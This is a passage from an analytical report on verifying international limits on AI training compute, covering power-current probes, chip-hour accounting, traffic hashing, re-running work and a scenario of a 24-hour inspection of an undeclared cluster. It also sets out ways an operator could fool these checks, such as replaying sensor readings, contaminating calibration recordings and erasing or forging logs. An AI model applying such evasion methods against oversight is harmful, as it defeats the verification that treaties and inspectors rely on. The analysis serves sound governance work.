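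The chip's own sensors can also reveal training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tested this with 93 kinds of training, 59 of them disguised. But the operator's software reads those sensors, so the operator could replay old readings while running something else.

Inspectors could record the permitted work and flag anything different, without having to learn what banned work looks like. Kimpson (2026) tested this on one H200 in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. A monitor of the chip's supply current caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, probes on 10,000 chips would raise more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for patterns across many chips.

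The recording of permitted work must also contain only permitted work. In one test, adding 90 seconds of training to a 28-minute calibration recording made the monitor miss every sample of one kind of hidden training, without raising extra alarms. Inspectors would therefore have to control what runs on the chip while they make the recording. That is much more intrusive than anything Article 6 of the Additional Protocol allows without further agreement.

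### Records and re-running work

A data centre could keep accounts of its chips' time, as a nuclear plant keeps accounts of its nuclear material. In 30 days, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. At the speed assumed above, reaching 10²⁴ operations takes about 700,000 chip-hours, so inspectors would need to account for more than 90% of the month's chip-hours to rule out a banned run. If the operator could spread the run over a year, inspectors would need to account for more than 99% of the year's chip-hours.

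*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes secure hardware that issues a receipt for each job. If the receipts account for the data centre's total capacity and none is for a banned run, the operator has shown that no such run took place. Without this hardware, inspectors have to check whether the operator's own records are accurate.

Inspectors could check a training run by repeating a short part of it. If the operator has saved the weights from the start of that part and the exact order of the data, a few steps should give almost the same result each time. Repeating the whole run would prove little because, as *SciCheck* (2026) explains, two runs with different random starting points produce different weights even when the operator is honest.

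A modest number of random checks can be enough to detect false records. If a share p of the records is false and inspectors check k of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Assuming that each false record fails the check, inspectors would need about 375 checks to have a 95% chance of catching an operator who falsified 0.8% of the records. They would also need a computer that both sides trust, since the operator would not want to hand over its model and the inspectors would not want to rely on the operator's machines.

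### Why nothing works like a swipe sample

Computing leaves almost nothing like the uranium particles that a swipe sample picks up. Its heat disperses, its electrical signals end when the work does, and the operator can overwrite its data. Wear might suggest that a chip has been used heavily, but no known test of the silicon can show whether the chip trained a banned model or served a chatbot.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes creating a lasting trace by putting a device on every data cable between the cluster and the outside world. The device would compute a hash of all the traffic, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The inspectorate would keep the hashes and the operator would keep the data. Months later, inspectors could pick a hash at random and demand the matching data for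 checking in a secure facility.

An operator who had erased the data could not satisfy that demand, so the erasure would become evidence. A hash is even better evidence than a uranium particle in this respect, because the inspectorate already holds it when the dispute begins. But the device monitors only what enters and leaves. Secret work could go on inside until someone tried to send out the results, and a person could still carry them out on a drive. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

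The bigger limitation is that inspectors have to install the equipment beforehand, so they can use it only at sites they already know about. Swipe samples are most valuable at undeclared sites. The closest equivalent for those sites would be a tamper-proof log inside each chip, which would stay with the chip if it were moved to a hidden cluster. Baker and colleagues consider such features promising but find that they still face unsolved technical problems and severe security risks, including untrustworthy suppliers.

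Until chips have such logs, people are the most likely source of evidence about past work at a hidden site. A technician may remember a training run long after the operator has deleted its files. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes and interviews as the methods closest to ready, though their success depends on how many people know about the work and how loyal they are. An inspectorate with exactly the IAEA's rights could not compel those interviews.

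### Protecting weights and other secrets

A state would want to protect a model's weights, the company's algorithms and its customers' data. It might also want to conceal military or intelligence work on the same chips. Article 7 of the Additional Protocol would cover commercial secrets, but its grounds for restricting access don't clearly cover ordinary military work, so an AI agreement would probably need to add a ground. Scher and colleagues would let inspectors use different methods at different clusters, depending partly on how sensitive each cluster is for national security.

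Walking through a data centre reveals much less than walking through a centrifuge workshop. Nobody can see a model's weights by looking at a server, and staff can easily turn off screens and cover labels. The danger arises when inspectors connect a device, because a drive plugged into the wrong port could take only minutes to copy a model that cost billions to develop, and the copy would work as well as the original.

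Even a probe that doesn't read the data directly may reveal too much. Gargiulo and Kulp note that attackers have used similar physical signals to recover the design and weights of AI models and to reconstruct what users typed. An operator would have good reason to object to a probe that took ten million readings a second. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their method still worked well with 1/256 as many readings, and a building's electricity meter would reveal far less. A sealed instrument could also report only "training" or "no training", like a nuclear information barrier.

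The hashing device would use optical splitters, which divide a beam of light into identical copies, to let the operator see everything sent to the inspectorate. The operator could confirm that only hashes were leaving, and neither side would have to trust a chip supplied by the other.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes re-running disputed work in a data centre that both sides have examined and can guard together. The operator would send in the work, and only the result of the check would come out. Some Nvidia chips already offer a version of this called confidential computing, which shields data during processing and can prove which program is running. But Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that existing chips might not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

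Zero-knowledge proofs could also let an operator prove that a calculation was correct without revealing it. But Kimpson and colleagues cite a finding that an operator can use a "hollow" model to pass such proofs for inference with little computation.

| Method | What inspectors could learn | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | How many chips a place holds, and whether they stay there | Usable now |
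| Meter on a building's power supply | Whether training is probably under way | Tested in simulations |
| Probe on a chip's power cable | Whether the chip is training, or doing undeclared work | Tested on single chips |
| Hashes of network traffic | Whether data shown later are the data that passed through | Design |
| Re-running work in a shared data centre | Whether declared work gave the declared results | Short stretches are repeatable, but the shared centre is a proposal |
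| Logs and receipts from secure chips | What each chip has done | Some features on sale, but not secure enough against states |

Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. That estimate seems fair for declared data centres, where each side can install and test equipment, but it is too optimistic for hidden ones, because their owners will not install the equipment.

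### A 24-hour visit to a suspected cluster

In the example of the country that declared 10,000 AI chips but imported 12,000, the country's explanation has not satisfied the inspectorate. A whistleblower has pointed to a warehouse with a row of chillers and a new two-megawatt power connection, which is about what the missing 2,000 chips would need. The inspectorate gives 24 hours' notice at 9 a.m. on Tuesday. The inspectors enter on Wednesday morning, and the country lets them stay until Thursday morning.

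At undeclared places, IAEA inspectors must first take environmental samples. That rule would make no sense at a data centre, because dust contains no trace of a training run. An AI agreement could instead let inspectors observe and measure from the start.

If the building is a cryptocurrency mine, the inspectors can probably see that within an hour, because the machines are different and staff can switch one on. The whistleblower would then have been mistaken about the building, but the 2,000 chips would still be missing.

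If the chips are there, they fill about 250 servers. The inspectors can count them in a morning, test 30 at random and compare the serial numbers with the manufacturer's shipping records. If these match, the inspectors have established the main facts, that the state had 2,000 undeclared chips and where they came from.

It is much harder to determine what the chips have been doing. The inspectors clamp a meter to the power supply and leave it running overnight. If the operator carelessly continues a large training run, the inspectors will probably detect it within minutes. A well-disguised run might go undetected for the full 24 hours, as 13% did in the simulations. More likely, the operator stopped training at 9.01 a.m. on Tuesday, and the meter records no sign of it.

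At the assumed speed, 2,000 chips take 14.5 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, so the operator could have completed two banned runs in the month before the visit. The inspectors can ask for the logs, but the operator may have erased them or forged them to show only weather forecasts. The electricity company's bills are harder to alter without outside help. They could show that the building used two megawatts day and night for months, but not what kind of work used the power.

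The state might also have emptied the building on Tuesday night. Removing 250 servers takes 125 hours of work, so ten people could do it in twelve and a half hours and fill two lorries. The inspectors would then find empty racks, thick power cables and chillers still connected. This equipment would show that the warehouse could have held the missing chips, but not that it did. The inspectors would have strong grounds for further questions, and satellite images from that night might show which way the lorries went.

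If the chips are still in the warehouse when inspectors arrive, the draft by Scher and colleagues would require the operator to power off any whose use inspectors cannot verify. Inspectors would then have to keep checking that those chips stay off. This would prevent another training run there, but it could not recover a model that the operator had already trained and copied elsewhere.
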